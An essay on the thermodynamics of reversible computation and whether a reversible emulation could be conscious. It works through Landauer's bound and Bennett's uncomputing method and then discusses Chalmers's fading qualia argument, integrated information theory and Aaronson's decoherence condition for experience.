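# Whether a reversible computation could be conscious, and what follows for welfare per unit of energy

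## The cost of erasing information, and how a computer can avoid it

A reversible computer never discards information, so its previous state can always be worked out from its current one. Discarding a bit requires a minimum amount of energy, but no one has found such a minimum for computation itself, so in principle a reversible computer could run for a very long time on very little energy. Would a mind realized by such a computation have experiences, or does experience require physical events that can't be undone? The answer affects how much good or bad experience a joule of energy could support.

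### Why erasing a bit releases heat

The IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961) that erasing information must dissipate a minimum amount of energy. He considered a memory made of one particle that sits in either of two wells separated by a barrier, where the left well stands for 0 and the right well for 1. Resetting the bit means leaving the particle on the right wherever it started. Someone who knows that the particle is on the left can push it over the barrier and recover all the energy used as it rolls down the far side, and someone who knows that it is on the right can leave it there. But these are different procedures, and a computer applies the same one whatever the data.

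Without friction, no single push can bring the particle to rest in the right well from both starting points. To see why, Landauer imagined the motion in reverse. A particle at rest in the right well would have to end up in two different places under the same force, but the laws of mechanics give each starting point only one future. With friction the reset is easy, because the particle settles in the right well and loses its leftover energy as heat.

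Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, later gave the argument a more general form. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, divides a computer and its surroundings into the parts that carry the data and everything else. Together these form a closed system. Under the basic laws of motion, classical or quantum, two different states of a closed system never evolve into the same state, so its entropy stays constant if every microscopic detail is counted. Entropy here measures how many states a system might be in, and equals k ln W for W equally likely states, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Resetting a random bit reduces its possible states from two to one, and so its entropy from k ln 2 to zero. The total cannot fall, so the entropy of the parts that do not carry data must rise by at least k ln 2. If surroundings at temperature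 T absorb this much entropy as heat, they gain kT ln 2 of energy.

This quantity is the Landauer bound. With k = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, it is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K, about room temperature, so one joule is enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures at the bound. *Computers That Can Run Backwards* (American Scientist, 2017) gives the example of a machine with 10¹² transistors, each switching 10¹² times a second, which would lose about 3 kilowatts in this way. It also reports that two groups confirmed the bound by experiment in 2012. The entropy usually leaves as heat, but Bennett notes that a machine could also export it by scrambling the arrangement of something in its surroundings.

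Some philosophers of physics doubt that Landauer's principle adds anything. John Earman and John Norton object that it is not independent of the second law of thermodynamics, which says that total entropy never decreases. Bennett largely grants this and calls the principle a consequence or restatement of the second law, but he defends it because it corrects a mistake that very good physicists made. Bennett (1982) recounts in *The Thermodynamics of Computation* that John von Neumann claimed in a 1949 lecture that a computer must dissipate at least kT ln 2 of energy for every elementary decision and every transmission of a bit. If that were right, any mind would have to dissipate some minimum amount of energy per thought. Under Landauer's principle, the minimum applies to destroying information, while measuring, copying and calculating have no minimum of their own.

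### Computing without losing information

The trouble is that ordinary computers destroy information all the time. They build their calculations from gates such as AND, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1:

| a | b | a AND b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

An output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs. If all four inputs are equally likely, the input carries 2 bits of information and the output only 0.81, so a gate that keeps only its output loses 1.19 bits and must release at least 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K. (Landauer gives the minimum for a three-bit machine with the same loss as 1.18 kT, but that figure counts the loss in bits and omits the factor ln 2. With the factor included, the minimum is 0.82 kT.) A NOT gate loses nothing, because 0 always becomes 1 and 1 always becomes 0. A computation is logically reversible if and only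 if every output it can produce comes from exactly one input (Sagawa 2013, *Thermodynamic and Logical Reversibilities Revisited*).

AND fails the condition, but a larger gate that satisfies it can do the same work. The Toffoli gate takes three bits, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third only when the first two are both 1:

| Input (a, b, c) | Output (a, b, c′) |
|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
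| 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 1 0 |

No two rows on the right are the same, so the output always determines the input. When c starts at 0, the third output is a AND b. The gate is also its own inverse, because a second application flips the third bit exactly when the first did. With some inputs held constant, Toffoli gates can compute anything that conventional gates can.

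Tommaso Toffoli published the gate in 1980 as one of a family of reversible gates, but Landauer had already described it in 1961, as Thomsen (2012) points out in *Design of Reversible Computing Systems Logic, Languages, and Circuits*. Landauer concluded that a fully reversible machine would not be a useful computer. Every AND needs a fresh 0 in the third place and leaves behind unneeded bits, so a long program accumulates intermediate results in memory. Clearing them at the end uses as much energy as the machine saved along the way. Supplying the fresh zeros beforehand is itself a reset, so it only moves the irreversible steps from running the program to loading it.

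### Compute, copy, uncompute

In 1973, Bennett showed how to avoid this. The machine produced the leftover bits by a known rule from data it still holds, so it can run the rule backwards and return them to zero without erasing anything. Running backwards would also undo the answer, so the machine first copies the answer to memory that the reversal leaves unchanged.

A two-gate circuit can illustrate the procedure. Suppose a machine has to find whether three input bits, a, b and c, are all 1. It has two working bits, w and v, and an output bit, o, all starting at 0. It copies a bit with a controlled-NOT gate, which flips a target bit if a control bit is 1, so a target that starts at 0 ends up equal to the control. The table shows how all six bits change, in the order a b c w v o, for two inputs.

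| Stage | Operation | Input 1 1 1 | Input 1 1 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 0 0 |
| Compute | flip w if a and b are 1 | 1 1 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 1 0 0 |
| Compute | flip v if w and c are 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 1 0 0 |
| Copy | flip o if v is 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 0 1 0 0 |
| Uncompute | flip v if w and c are 1 | 1 1 1 1 0 1 | 1 1 0 1 0 0 |
| Uncompute | flip w if a and b are 1 | 1 1 1 0 0 1 | 1 1 0 0 0 0 |

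At the end, the output bit holds the right answer, the inputs are intact, and both working bits are back at 0. A conventional machine would have reset w and v by erasure, releasing heat each time. The order of the last two steps matters because if the machine cleared w first, then for the input 1 1 1 the condition "w and c are 1" would no longer hold, and v would stay at 1.

In *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, Bennett proves that the method works for any computation. He starts with a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape, and gives it two extra tapes. On one, the history tape, the machine records which rule it applied at each step, so that it can always reconstruct the previous state. When the calculation ends, the machine copies the answer onto the other extra tape and then retraces every step in reverse order, which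 blanks the history tape. The machine can do this because it wrote the history itself, by steps it can reverse; the method would not clear a tape of random data that someone had found.

The reversible machine takes only about twice as many steps, but a calculation of a billion steps needs room for a billion records. Bennett showed how to reduce the memory needed by splitting the job into segments and clearing the history after each one, which doubles the time again. For a job of ν steps that uses s squares of ordinary memory, the temporary storage is then about 2√(νs) squares. With a billion steps and a thousand squares, that is two million squares instead of a billion.

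A reversible computer cannot in general clear its input. If two inputs give the same answer, keeping only the answer would merge them, which the computer must avoid. A computer that keeps taking in new data from outside will therefore tend to fill up unless it erases at some point. Bennett gives a longer, seven-stage procedure that also clears the input, for cases where the answer determines the input and a program is available to compute the input from the answer.

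### Three meanings of "irreversible"

So far "irreversible" has had its logical meaning, that a step loses information about the state before it. The standard example is the reset, which sends both 0 and 1 to the same value. A step can also be irreversible without looking like erasure. When two branches of a program lead to the same next instruction, the machine merges two states into one if it keeps no record of which branch it came from.

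In thermodynamics, a process is irreversible if it raises the total entropy of the system and its surroundings. The usual example is a gas that spreads from one half of a box into the empty half when the partition between them is removed. The gas gives off no heat, but putting it back takes work, which ends up as heat. Sagawa (2017) notes in *Second law, entropy production, and reversibility in thermodynamics of information* that removing the partition slowly makes no difference, because the gas still expands freely once there is a gap.

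The remaining sense comes from quantum mechanics. Decoherence is the spread of information about a quantum system into its surroundings, which destroys observable interference. Suppose an atom travels along two paths at once and forms an interference pattern where the paths meet. If a photon bounces off the atom on the way and flies off into space, the photon carries a record of the path and the pattern disappears. Restoring the pattern would require catching the photon and reversing the encounter. Frank (2017) explains in *Back to the Future* that the exact quantum state of the system and its surroundings together still evolves reversibly and its entropy stays constant, but a description that leaves out the distant parts shows decoherence and a rise in apparent entropy.

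A logically irreversible step can be thermodynamically reversible, and erasure is the clearest case. When a machine very slowly resets a random bit, the step is logically irreversible and releases kT ln 2 of heat. But the memory's entropy falls by k ln 2 and that of the surroundings rises by the same amount, so the total does not change and the process is thermodynamically reversible. Running it in reverse would let the blank bit become random again and turn kT ln 2 of heat from the surroundings into useful work. Blank memory is in this respect a fuel, as Bennett remarks of a tape full of zeros. Sagawa extends the point to every logically irreversible computation, which a suitable device can carry out with no net production of entropy in the limit of very slow operation.

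If the same reset acts on a bit whose value was already fixed, the surroundings still gain k ln 2 of entropy, but the memory has none to lose, so the total rises. Bennett compares this to letting a gas expand freely and then compressing it back to its original volume. This is the normal situation in a computer, where each intermediate result follows from the input. The philosopher Orly Shenker used that fact to argue against Landauer, on the grounds that a deterministic machine passes through only one chain of states and so never really merges two. Bennett replies that a reset built to handle either value wastes the energy anyway. He says the single chain of states does prove that one can always rewrite the program in reversible steps and avoid the waste. His reply seems right, since the heat depends on the procedure the hardware carries out and not only on the data it processes.

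| Process | Logically | Memory's entropy | Surroundings' entropy | Thermodynamically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow reset of a random bit | irreversible | −k ln 2 | +k ln 2 | reversible |
| The same reset on a known bit | irreversible | 0 | +k ln 2 | irreversible |
| Toffoli gate, ideal slow hardware | reversible | 0 | about 0 | nearly reversible |
| Toffoli gate, ordinary chip | reversible | 0 | far above k ln 2 | irreversible |

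The last row is the opposite case from slow erasure. Toffoli gates built from ordinary transistors will run hot, because each time the circuit grounds a charged wire, all the energy of that signal turns into heat, even if the logic lost no information. Large and fast components dissipate far more than the bound requires, including in biology. Bennett's 1982 review gives about 10¹¹ kT for a single discharge of a neuron, against 20 to 100 kT for each unit that a cell's molecular machinery adds when it copies a gene. Logical reversibility only removes the lower bound on heat, and how close real reversible hardware can get to zero depends on engineering. *The (absence of a) relationship between thermodynamic and logical reversibility* states the general result that neither logical nor thermodynamic reversibility implies the other.

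By these definitions, a machine could be reversible in both the logical and the thermodynamic sense and still take part in decoherence at every step. Bennett's favourite design for a reversible computer is a "Brownian" one, in which the random jostling of molecules moves the machine back and forth along its chain of states while a weak force nudges it forward. Its logic is reversible, and it produces almost no net entropy when run slowly. But its parts constantly collide with their surroundings, and the collisions leave traces of where those parts are, much as the photon did with the atom. These traces need not add to the entropy of a bit that is definitely 0 or definitely 1, because such a bit has no interference to lose. People disagree about whether experience requires decoherence, and whether taking part in it this way would be enough.

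Functionalism holds that mental states depend on a system's causal organization, not on its material or waste heat, so a reversible computation can be conscious. A rival view holds that consciousness requires decoherence that nobody can undo in practice, so a computation that someone could fully reverse, down to its quantum state, would have no experience. A third view holds that a conscious being must dissipate energy because it observes the world with a finite memory and so has to forget.

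## The view that a reversible computation can be conscious

If running the right program is enough for experience, as functionalists hold, and any program can run reversibly, then a reversible machine can have experiences. Corbin (2001) argues roughly this way in a mailing-list post, *Reversible Computation and Experience*. The functionalists he knew all agreed that a Turing machine running the right program would be conscious, and Bennett had shown that any computation can be done reversibly. This argument only persuades people who are already functionalists. The philosopher David Chalmers has tried to support a form of functionalism without assuming it, and his argument extends naturally to reversible hardware.

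### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends what he calls organizational invariance, the principle that any system with the same fine-grained functional organization as a conscious being has exactly the same experiences. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.) A functional organization consists of components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the others and on outside input. The description must be detailed enough to determine how the system would behave, which for a brain probably means describing individual neurons, but it doesn't specify what the components are made of.

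Suppose the principle is false, and a silicon copy of Chalmers's brain, which he calls Robot, has his organization but no experience. Between the two lies a series of possible systems. In the first, a chip with the same inputs and outputs replaces one neuron. In the next, chips replace two, and so on until no neurons are left. Every system behaves the same way. Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game, looking at bright red and yellow uniforms and suffering from a headache, while Robot, at the other end of the series, feels nothing. What do the systems in between experience?

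Experience might vanish all at once, when a chip replaces one particular neuron. Chalmers thinks this is very unlikely, because it would require a law of nature with a sudden jump at an arbitrary point, and no known fundamental law has one. If experience fades gradually instead, there is a system partway through the replacement that Chalmers calls Joe. Joe sees a tepid pink where Chalmers sees bright red, and feels a twinge where Chalmers has a headache. He still says that the colours are vivid, and as far as his functioning goes he believes it. He is rational and nothing in his processing has broken down, but he is wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that experience never fades, in which case Robot is conscious too.

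John Searle suggested that the patient might instead realize he was going blind while his mouth went on reporting colours. Chalmers replies that the neurons and chips still do exactly what the original neurons did, so nothing in the system could correspond to the patient's new belief that he is going blind.

A further thought experiment, dancing qualia, concerns the kind of experience a system has. Suppose the silicon copy sees blue where Chalmers sees red. Then somewhere in the series, two systems must differ in at most a tenth of their parts yet have noticeably different experiences. Chalmers imagines installing the silicon part of one in the other as a backup circuit, with a switch between it and the original neurons. If he flipped the switch back and forth while looking at an apple, his experience would alternate between red and blue, but he would notice nothing. *How to resist the Fading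 Qualia Argument* (Mogensen 2025) reports that Chalmers first thought this the more powerful argument but now prefers the fading qualia argument.

Chalmers accepts that fading and dancing qualia involve no contradiction, and argues only that they are unlikely given the laws of nature in our world. He also extends the series beyond chips to tiny people, who could take over the work of the neurons and then double up on their tasks, leaving written records of each component's state, until one person does everything. The extension matters because an emulation would normally run on a computer in which a few processors do the work of many neurons in turn.

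### Replacing gates one at a time

Nobody seems to have published a version of this argument for reversible gates, so the extension below is probably new. Corbin's post comes closest, but it has no replacement series. Chalmers has not endorsed the extension.

An engineer could take a conscious emulation on a conventional computer and replace one AND gate with a Toffoli gate whose third bit starts at 0, adding a store for the old inputs once the emulation has finished with them. The new gate gives the same output as the old one for every input, so the rest of the emulation carries on as before. The differences are that the store slowly fills up and the machine no longer has to turn the discarded inputs into heat. *NMR Quantum Computation* points out that the gate computes NAND if its third bit starts at 1. NAND gates are enough to build any logic circuit, so an emulation made only of them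 would need just one kind of replacement.

We then replace a second gate, and a third, until the computer erases nothing. The emulated person talks about the basketball game in the same way at every stage. If there is no experience at the end, a functionalist can ask which replacement ended it. Either replacing one gate among billions eliminated the experience, or it faded gradually, and halfway through the person sincerely described half-faded experiences as vivid.

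The switch can be adapted too, for an emulation built entirely from reversible gates. In one position the machine keeps its history record, and in the other it erases each entry after a second, when the entry no longer influences anything the emulated person thinks or says. If experience required erasure, flipping the switch would turn the person's experience, including any pain, on and off. In his own thought experiment, Chalmers similarly holds that a backup circuit not yet connected to his processing is as irrelevant to his experience as something he has eaten.

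This seems a strong argument against the view that consciousness depends on erasure itself. It is weaker against the view, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested, that experience is tied to decoherence, because traces of a record can leak into the surroundings even while the record is kept in memory.

The argument has a small gap because reversible hardware gets close to zero dissipation only when it runs slowly, and a slow circuit can't simply be swapped into a fast one. Chalmers deals with this by slowing the whole system down before making the replacement. Speed itself could still affect experience, but he thinks it would be arbitrary for speed to matter when nothing else about the hardware did.

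The argument also covers only the forward run. When a reversible computer uncomputes its history record, it does something the original emulation never did, so there is no matching behaviour to compare it with.

### Could a person fail to notice?

Both of Chalmers's thought experiments assume that a rational, attentive person would notice a large change in experience. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, denies that this assumption is safe. He sees nothing absurd in introspection missing a real difference if the signals that reach the front of the brain are exactly the same. Mogensen reports a related objection from Ned Block, who argues that on a natural reading Joe does have something wrong with him, because the processes he uses to examine his experience are misfiring. Chalmers says that Joe is functioning normally because he has the same organization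 as a normal person, but the dispute is about whether organization is all that counts.

These objections apply equally to replacing gates. An emulated person's report of no change shows only that the computation producing the report did not change. But the objections give no reason to think that experience would change when the gates do. A critic who denies that the reversible machine is conscious needs a separate reason to think that irreversibility matters to consciousness.

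Mogensen tries to avoid both the conclusion that experience fades and the conclusion that it suddenly disappears. Suppose that an experience is a particular pattern of activity across a whole brain, and that it has to be brain activity, much as water has to be H₂O. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it counts as brain activity. In the middle of the series, it is indeterminate whether the person has the original vivid experience, but they definitely have no other experience. So nobody in the series definitely mistakes a faint experience for a vivid one, and there is no definite point at which experience disappears.

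The reply works only if there are borderline cases of consciousness and experience belongs to activity across the whole brain rather than to small local patterns. Mogensen (2024), an earlier working paper with the same title, calls the first assumption controversial and lists Searle, Colin McGinn, Michael Tye and Chalmers among the philosophers who reject it.

To use the same reply for gates, someone would have to say that experience is a pattern of *irreversible* activity, and that it gradually becomes unclear whether a computer has any experience as it performs fewer erasures. Logically, this is hard to maintain, since a single erasure makes the whole computation irreversible. Dissipation is a better candidate because it comes in degrees. But Mogensen can motivate his version by saying that consciousness is biological, which doesn't help with gates, since the old and new ones are all non-biological.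 Someone who holds with *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms would normally deny, even before anyone replaced a gate, that the emulation was conscious.

### When the wiring matters

The gate argument depends on the assumption that adding a history record doesn't change the relevant organization. In one sense it doesn't, because the rest of the machine still passes through the same states in the same order as the original emulation. It would also have responded in the same way to different inputs, provided the machine had enough blank memory. If experience depends on the abstract computation, the extra registers don't affect it.

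But making the computation reversible adds parts to the physical machine and changes which parts act on each other. A gate that used to overwrite a bit now has to combine its result with a blank bit and pass the old values elsewhere. These changes could matter if experience depends on physical causal structure, as integrated information theory (IIT) holds. IIT, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, identifies an experience with the pattern of causes and effects that a physical system has on itself. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) stresses that under IIT, two systems can go through identical sequences of overall states and still differ in how much they integrate information. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that even parts that do nothing can count under IIT, so a history register could matter even if it is idle.

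*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) gives formulas that can be applied to a small example. Take two bits, A and B, both currently 0, that update together in steps. Under a many-to-one rule, both become A XOR B, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The states 00 and 11 both lead to 00, while 01 and 10 both lead to 11, so the rule loses one bit of information. The obvious reversible version is the controlled-NOT gate, in which B still becomes A XOR B but A keeps its old value as a record.

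The theory measures how much the current state fixes the next one by

*p*(next | now) × log₂ [*p*(next | now) / *p*(next)],

where *p*(next) is the average over all current states, taken as equally likely. The many-to-one rule sends 00 to 00 with certainty, and half of all states lead there, which gives 1 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1. The unit is the "ibit", a bit weighted by a probability. For the past, the corresponding formula is

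*p*(previous | now) × log₂ [*p*(now | previous) / *p*(now)].

The previous state might have been 00 or 11, with probability 0.5 each, so the result is 0.5 × log₂(1/0.5) = 0.5 ibits. Under the controlled-NOT rule, only 00 leads to 00, and both figures rise to log₂(1/0.25) = 2 ibits. When different states lead to the same next state, the present state carries less information about the previous one, and reversible logic avoids that loss.

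Under the theory, a conscious system must also be integrated, meaning that any split reduces its power over itself. The test is to replace the signals between parts with random noise, measure the loss for the past and for the future, and keep the smaller. In the many-to-one system, cutting the connection from A to B halves the probability of the next state. The loss is 1 ibit for the future and 0.5 for the past, so the result is 0.5. Cutting the connection from B to A also gives 0.5, and cutting both gives 1. The weakest split is the one with the smallest loss per connection cut. Here all three splits tie at 0.5, and the rule for ties is to use the largest total loss, so the system's integration is 1 ibit.

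In the controlled-NOT system, A depends only on itself. Cutting the connection from B to A changes nothing, so the integrated information is zero. Crossing the gate's output wires, so that A receives the XOR of the two bits and B receives A's old value, keeps the system reversible but makes each bit affect the other. The integrated information is then 2 ibits.

| Next A | Next B | Reversible? | Information about next state | Information about previous state | Integrated information |
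|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A XOR B | A XOR B | no | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A | A XOR B | yes | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A XOR B | A | yes | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The numbers in the table are a new calculation from the published formulas. The calculation leaves out one further test, which requires the pair to have more integrated information than any overlapping set of parts. *Measuring the integrated information of a quantum mechanism* (Albantakis, Prentner and Durham, 2023) analyses a single use of the controlled-NOT gate, without feeding the outputs back in, and finds the same kind of loss when the record is missing. When the input is 10 and the output is 11, the XOR bit alone specifies only 0.5 ibits about its cause, because an input of 01 would also have made it 1.

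So IIT doesn't rule out consciousness in a system just because its logic is reversible. Making a system reversible can lower its integrated information to zero or raise it, depending on where the record is stored. *Is Consciousness Computable?* (2014) even proposes that the integration of information in human cognition is not lossy, partly because combining memories by XOR would destroy them. However, the two-bit examples don't show what would happen in a mind. No two-bit reversible gate can perform every computation (*The Classification of Reversible Bit Operations* (2015)), so a reversible mind would need larger gates and many more registers.

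IIT does not clearly place a history record outside the conscious system. The theory requires each part of a conscious system to affect the rest and be affected by it, and a pure record is only affected. If the record were outside, IIT would hold it fixed, which would leave the original many-to-one circuit intact. But the blank bits do act on the circuit, because a Toffoli gate gives the opposite output if its third bit starts at 1 instead of 0. For quantum circuits, Albantakis and colleagues say that one cannot ignore such helper bits without taking an outside observer's point of view, and usually cannot hold them fixed either. Judging a particular reversible machine would require a calculation for its actual wiring.

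IIT implies, though, that most emulations would not be conscious, whether or not they are reversible. Tononi and Christof Koch suspect in *Consciousness* (2014) that a computer simulating a brain would break up into many tiny systems, each with little integrated information. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes a computer of 117 logic gates that simulates a system of four. The two are functionally equivalent, but the computer as a whole has zero integrated information. IIT does allow for a conscious silicon brain if its physical causal structure closely resembles that of a natural brain (*What we are is more than what we do* (2021)). Under IIT, reversibility could affect whether an emulation is conscious only on hardware of that kind.

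The functionalist and the IIT theorist therefore disagree about the gate series mainly because they disagree about computers. Chalmers would say that switching between two circuits with identical outputs but different integrated information raises the dancing qualia problem again. A defender of IIT has to accept that experience can change without the person being able to report it, and Schwitzgebel's objection makes that easier to accept.

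### Is the brain already reversible?

A different argument that a reversible computation can be conscious comes from physics. Toffoli (1980), in *Reversible Computing*, recommends reversible logic partly because it matches the microscopic laws of physics, which physicists presume to be strictly reversible. If they are, no computer ever really destroys a bit, and Frank calls irreversible operations "a convenient fiction". A brain, together with everything it interacts with, would also evolve reversibly, and people are conscious. So experience could not require information to be destroyed at the most basic level.

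The premise depends on how one interprets quantum mechanics. In theories where quantum states spontaneously collapse, the state after a collapse retains almost no information about the state before, so the basic laws are not reversible. Interpretations without collapse do not have this problem.

Even if the premise is right, experience may require an open subsystem like the brain, which constantly passes heat and information to its surroundings. The reversibility of the larger whole would then be irrelevant. Similarly, an animal inside a closed system still needs food, even though the system's total energy never changes.

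The reply defeats the simple version of the argument. Finding a conscious part in a reversible whole does not show that the part could be conscious if it were reversible on its own. But the reply doesn't yet rule out a conscious reversible computer, because the brain should be compared with the active part of a reversible emulation, and the brain plus its surroundings with the active part plus its history record. The active part is also an open subsystem. It passes its old bits to the history record, so someone who looked at the active part alone would see different states merge, as they do in a brain.

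The remaining difference is that the computer stores the departing bits in order and can retrieve them, while the brain scatters its bits among countless molecules and photons. Anyone who relies on openness to rule out the reversible mind has to explain why present experience should depend on whether information that has already left could be recovered. Frank regards entropy as an illusion of beings with limited knowledge, which would make the difference look superficial. But scattering has real physical consequences, and in practice no one can recover light that has left the Earth.

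IIT faces a version of the same problem. Neurons perform many-to-one operations, but if the basic laws of physics are reversible, the information a neuron loses about its inputs must pass into its surroundings. Albantakis and colleagues leave to future work whether and how irreversible logic can emerge from reversible quantum circuits. An explanation that justifies leaving out this information when applying IIT to a brain might also justify leaving out a reversible computer's history record, unless it matters that the brain's information can't be recovered.

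## The view that consciousness requires irreversible decoherence

A working brain constantly leaks information about itself into its surroundings, and nobody can recover it. *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, a talk Aaronson gave at an IBM workshop in 2014, explores the possibility that experience depends on this leak, which functionalists treat as a side effect. On this view, a conscious system must run the right computation and also "participate fully in the Arrow of Time", which means that it continually amplifies microscopic fluctuations, such as the spin directions of a few particles, into large, stable records that anyone could copy. Decoherence must make the amplification irreversible, and the amplification must be part of how the system works.

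He thinks the idea deserves a hearing but doesn't claim that it is true, and he billed the talk as entertainment. He offers the condition as necessary but not sufficient, since stars and asteroids produce decoherence all the time. He sees no evidence that the brain is a quantum computer, and he rejects the idea that consciousness causes decoherence. He wants a principled way to rule out consciousness in some systems, not an explanation of why anything has experiences. He mentions that our sense of time passing may depend on the second law of thermodynamics, but admits that he has no a priori argument he finds convincing. He argues instead that the condition would settle many puzzles about minds at once.

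### Puzzles the condition would settle

One puzzle starts from a thought experiment called the Vaidman bomb. A package may contain a bomb that explodes if anyone checks for it. A quantum device can be partly in a state of checking and partly in a state of not checking, and each state has an amplitude, a number whose square gives the probability of finding the device in that state. Suppose the device makes 1,000 shifts towards checking, each with an amplitude of 0.001. If there is no bomb, the shifts add up to an amplitude of roughly 1, so the device will probably end up in the checking state. If there is a bomb, the explosion in the checking state would decohere the two states, so the shifts can't add up. Each shift then has a probability of 0.001², or one in a million, of setting off the bomb, which makes the total probability about one in a thousand. The device's final state is therefore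 a good indication of whether there is a bomb, and the bomb almost never explodes.

If the bomb is replaced with an emulation of a person, and the check with a yes-or-no question, the person can answer "yes" even though the emulation ran with a total probability of only one in a thousand. Was the person conscious only to that small extent, or was the whole system conscious? A reader of Aaronson's blog suggested using the method to find out whether a plan would make people suffer, without causing any suffering. But if an emulation counts fully whenever it runs with any amplitude, the method would repeat the suffering 1,000 times. Under the proposed condition, these questions don't arise, because the amplitudes add up only if the computer protects the emulation from decoherence, and an emulation protected in that way has no experience.

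Boltzmann brains raise a different problem. If the universe lasts forever, quantum mechanics seems to allow a tiny chance that a brain with a living person's exact experiences and memories will appear out of empty space. Over infinite time there would be infinitely many such brains, so anyone should conclude that they are probably one. Cosmologists disagree about whether to reject a theory that implies this. Aaronson's condition would remove the problem, because a Boltzmann brain produces no lasting decoherence and so wouldn't be conscious. He notes that Kim Boddy, Sean Carroll and Jason Pollack reached a similar conclusion by another route. They argued that empty space in the distant future stays in one unchanging state, and that although a measurement might find a brain there, nobody will be around to make the measurement.

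A larger fluctuation could contain a brain and enough surroundings for it to decohere. When a reader raised this, Aaronson added that the fluctuations a conscious system amplifies should be left over from the very early universe. A Boltzmann brain has no causal connection to that period.

The condition settles some puzzles by declaring the awkward cases unconscious, but that is only weak evidence for it. Another reader pointed out that similar puzzles about counting observers arise for biological brains in vats, which the condition doesn't exclude. Aaronson agreed, but thinks copying makes the puzzles much worse, because people can refuse to think of themselves as a random member of a group of different people but can hardly leave their exact duplicates out of the group. John Searle's view that only brains have the right "biological causal powers" would also rule out conscious computers,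 but Aaronson objects that Searle never explains what those powers are. Aaronson insists that any dividing line must depend on physical facts that outsiders can check, so that nobody could use it to deny the consciousness of aliens or a disliked minority.

### Why a system that can be copied would fail

Aaronson requires that the fluctuations affect what the system does, in a way that no one can separate from its functioning. He said this in reply to a reader who argued that every large object satisfies the condition, since nobody could undo all the physical effects of touching a stapler. A laptop decoheres constantly and gives off heat, but it fails this requirement because the voltages in its transistors determine what it will do next, and an engineer could in principle read them without damaging it.

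He calls a description like this a clean digital abstraction layer. It is a large-scale description of a system that outsiders can obtain without destroying the system, and that predicts its behaviour very accurately if they know its environment. Any quantum effects appear in it only as random noise with known statistics. A Geiger counter has such a layer. Two counters pointed at identical sources will click at different times, but the clicks follow the same statistics, so the randomness can be treated as coming from outside the counter. Nobody knows whether a brain has such a layer. A scan of its wiring and the strengths of its synapses might be enough to predict a person's behaviour, or the prediction might also require the state of individual ion channels, which perhaps nobody could measure without destroying the brain.

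Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, an essay mainly about free will, explains why that second possibility would involve quantum mechanics. Future technology might overcome any merely practical obstacle to copying a brain, but it can't overcome the no-cloning theorem. According to this theorem, no physical process can turn one system in an unknown quantum state into two systems in that state. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in the state a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where a and b are the amplitudes of 0 and 1. Suppose a copier turns |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Quantum evolution is linear, so the copier must turn the combined state into

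a|00⟩ + b|11⟩.

Two separate copies of the qubit would instead be in the state

a²|00⟩ + ab|01⟩ + ab|10⟩ + b²|11⟩.

These can match only if a or b is zero, in which case the qubit was an ordinary 0 or 1 all along.

If unknown quantum states help steer a brain, an outsider might be unable to work out even the probabilities of what it will do. Economists call this kind of uncertainty Knightian, after Frank Knight. Randomness from a known source doesn't produce it. If the polarization of a laser beam drifts, for example, an observer can examine the laser and account for the drift. Aaronson therefore looks for quantum states that no one could trace back to any large object, so that the uncertainty goes back to the start of the universe. One possible carrier is the cosmic microwave background, radiation released about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. But the hot gas that released it might count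 as a large object too, and a person shielded from the radiation in a deep mine would apparently no longer be unpredictable in this way.

Such a state could affect a decision if, for example, one photon disturbed a few molecules near an ion channel, the channel opened, and the neuron fired. Aaronson says no one knows whether such amplification takes seconds, hours or days. The photon must also have no other large-scale effects, because an observer could use them to learn about the photon without touching the brain. He accepts that his picture would be false if brains turned out to be as predictable as computers with random-number generators.

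The 2014 talk doesn't specify where the fluctuations must come from. Aaronson is more precise in his 2016 talk, *Can computers become conscious?*, where he says that a conscious being must repeatedly amplify microscopic details that have gone unmeasured and unrecorded since the very early universe. This is a much stronger requirement than decoherence. Even if it could be met, it is hard to see why the age of a fluctuation should matter to what a person feels.

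Under Aaronson's ban on clean digital abstraction layers, a giant lookup table that listed a person's response to every possible series of stimuli would have no experience, even though it would behave just like the person. The same is true of an emulation in which everyone on Earth plays the part of one neuron by passing slips of paper. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. Aaronson doubts that an emulation run this way, with the only key hidden in another galaxy, could reproduce a conscious being, because fluctuations in the hardware would not be encrypted. If a computer ran an emulation three times and took a majority vote to catch errors, he thinks there could be three consciousnesses if and only if the runs were tied to different sets of decoherence events. This last answer is hard to reconcile with the others, because an ordinary digital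 emulation has a clean digital abstraction layer, so three runs of it should produce no consciousness.

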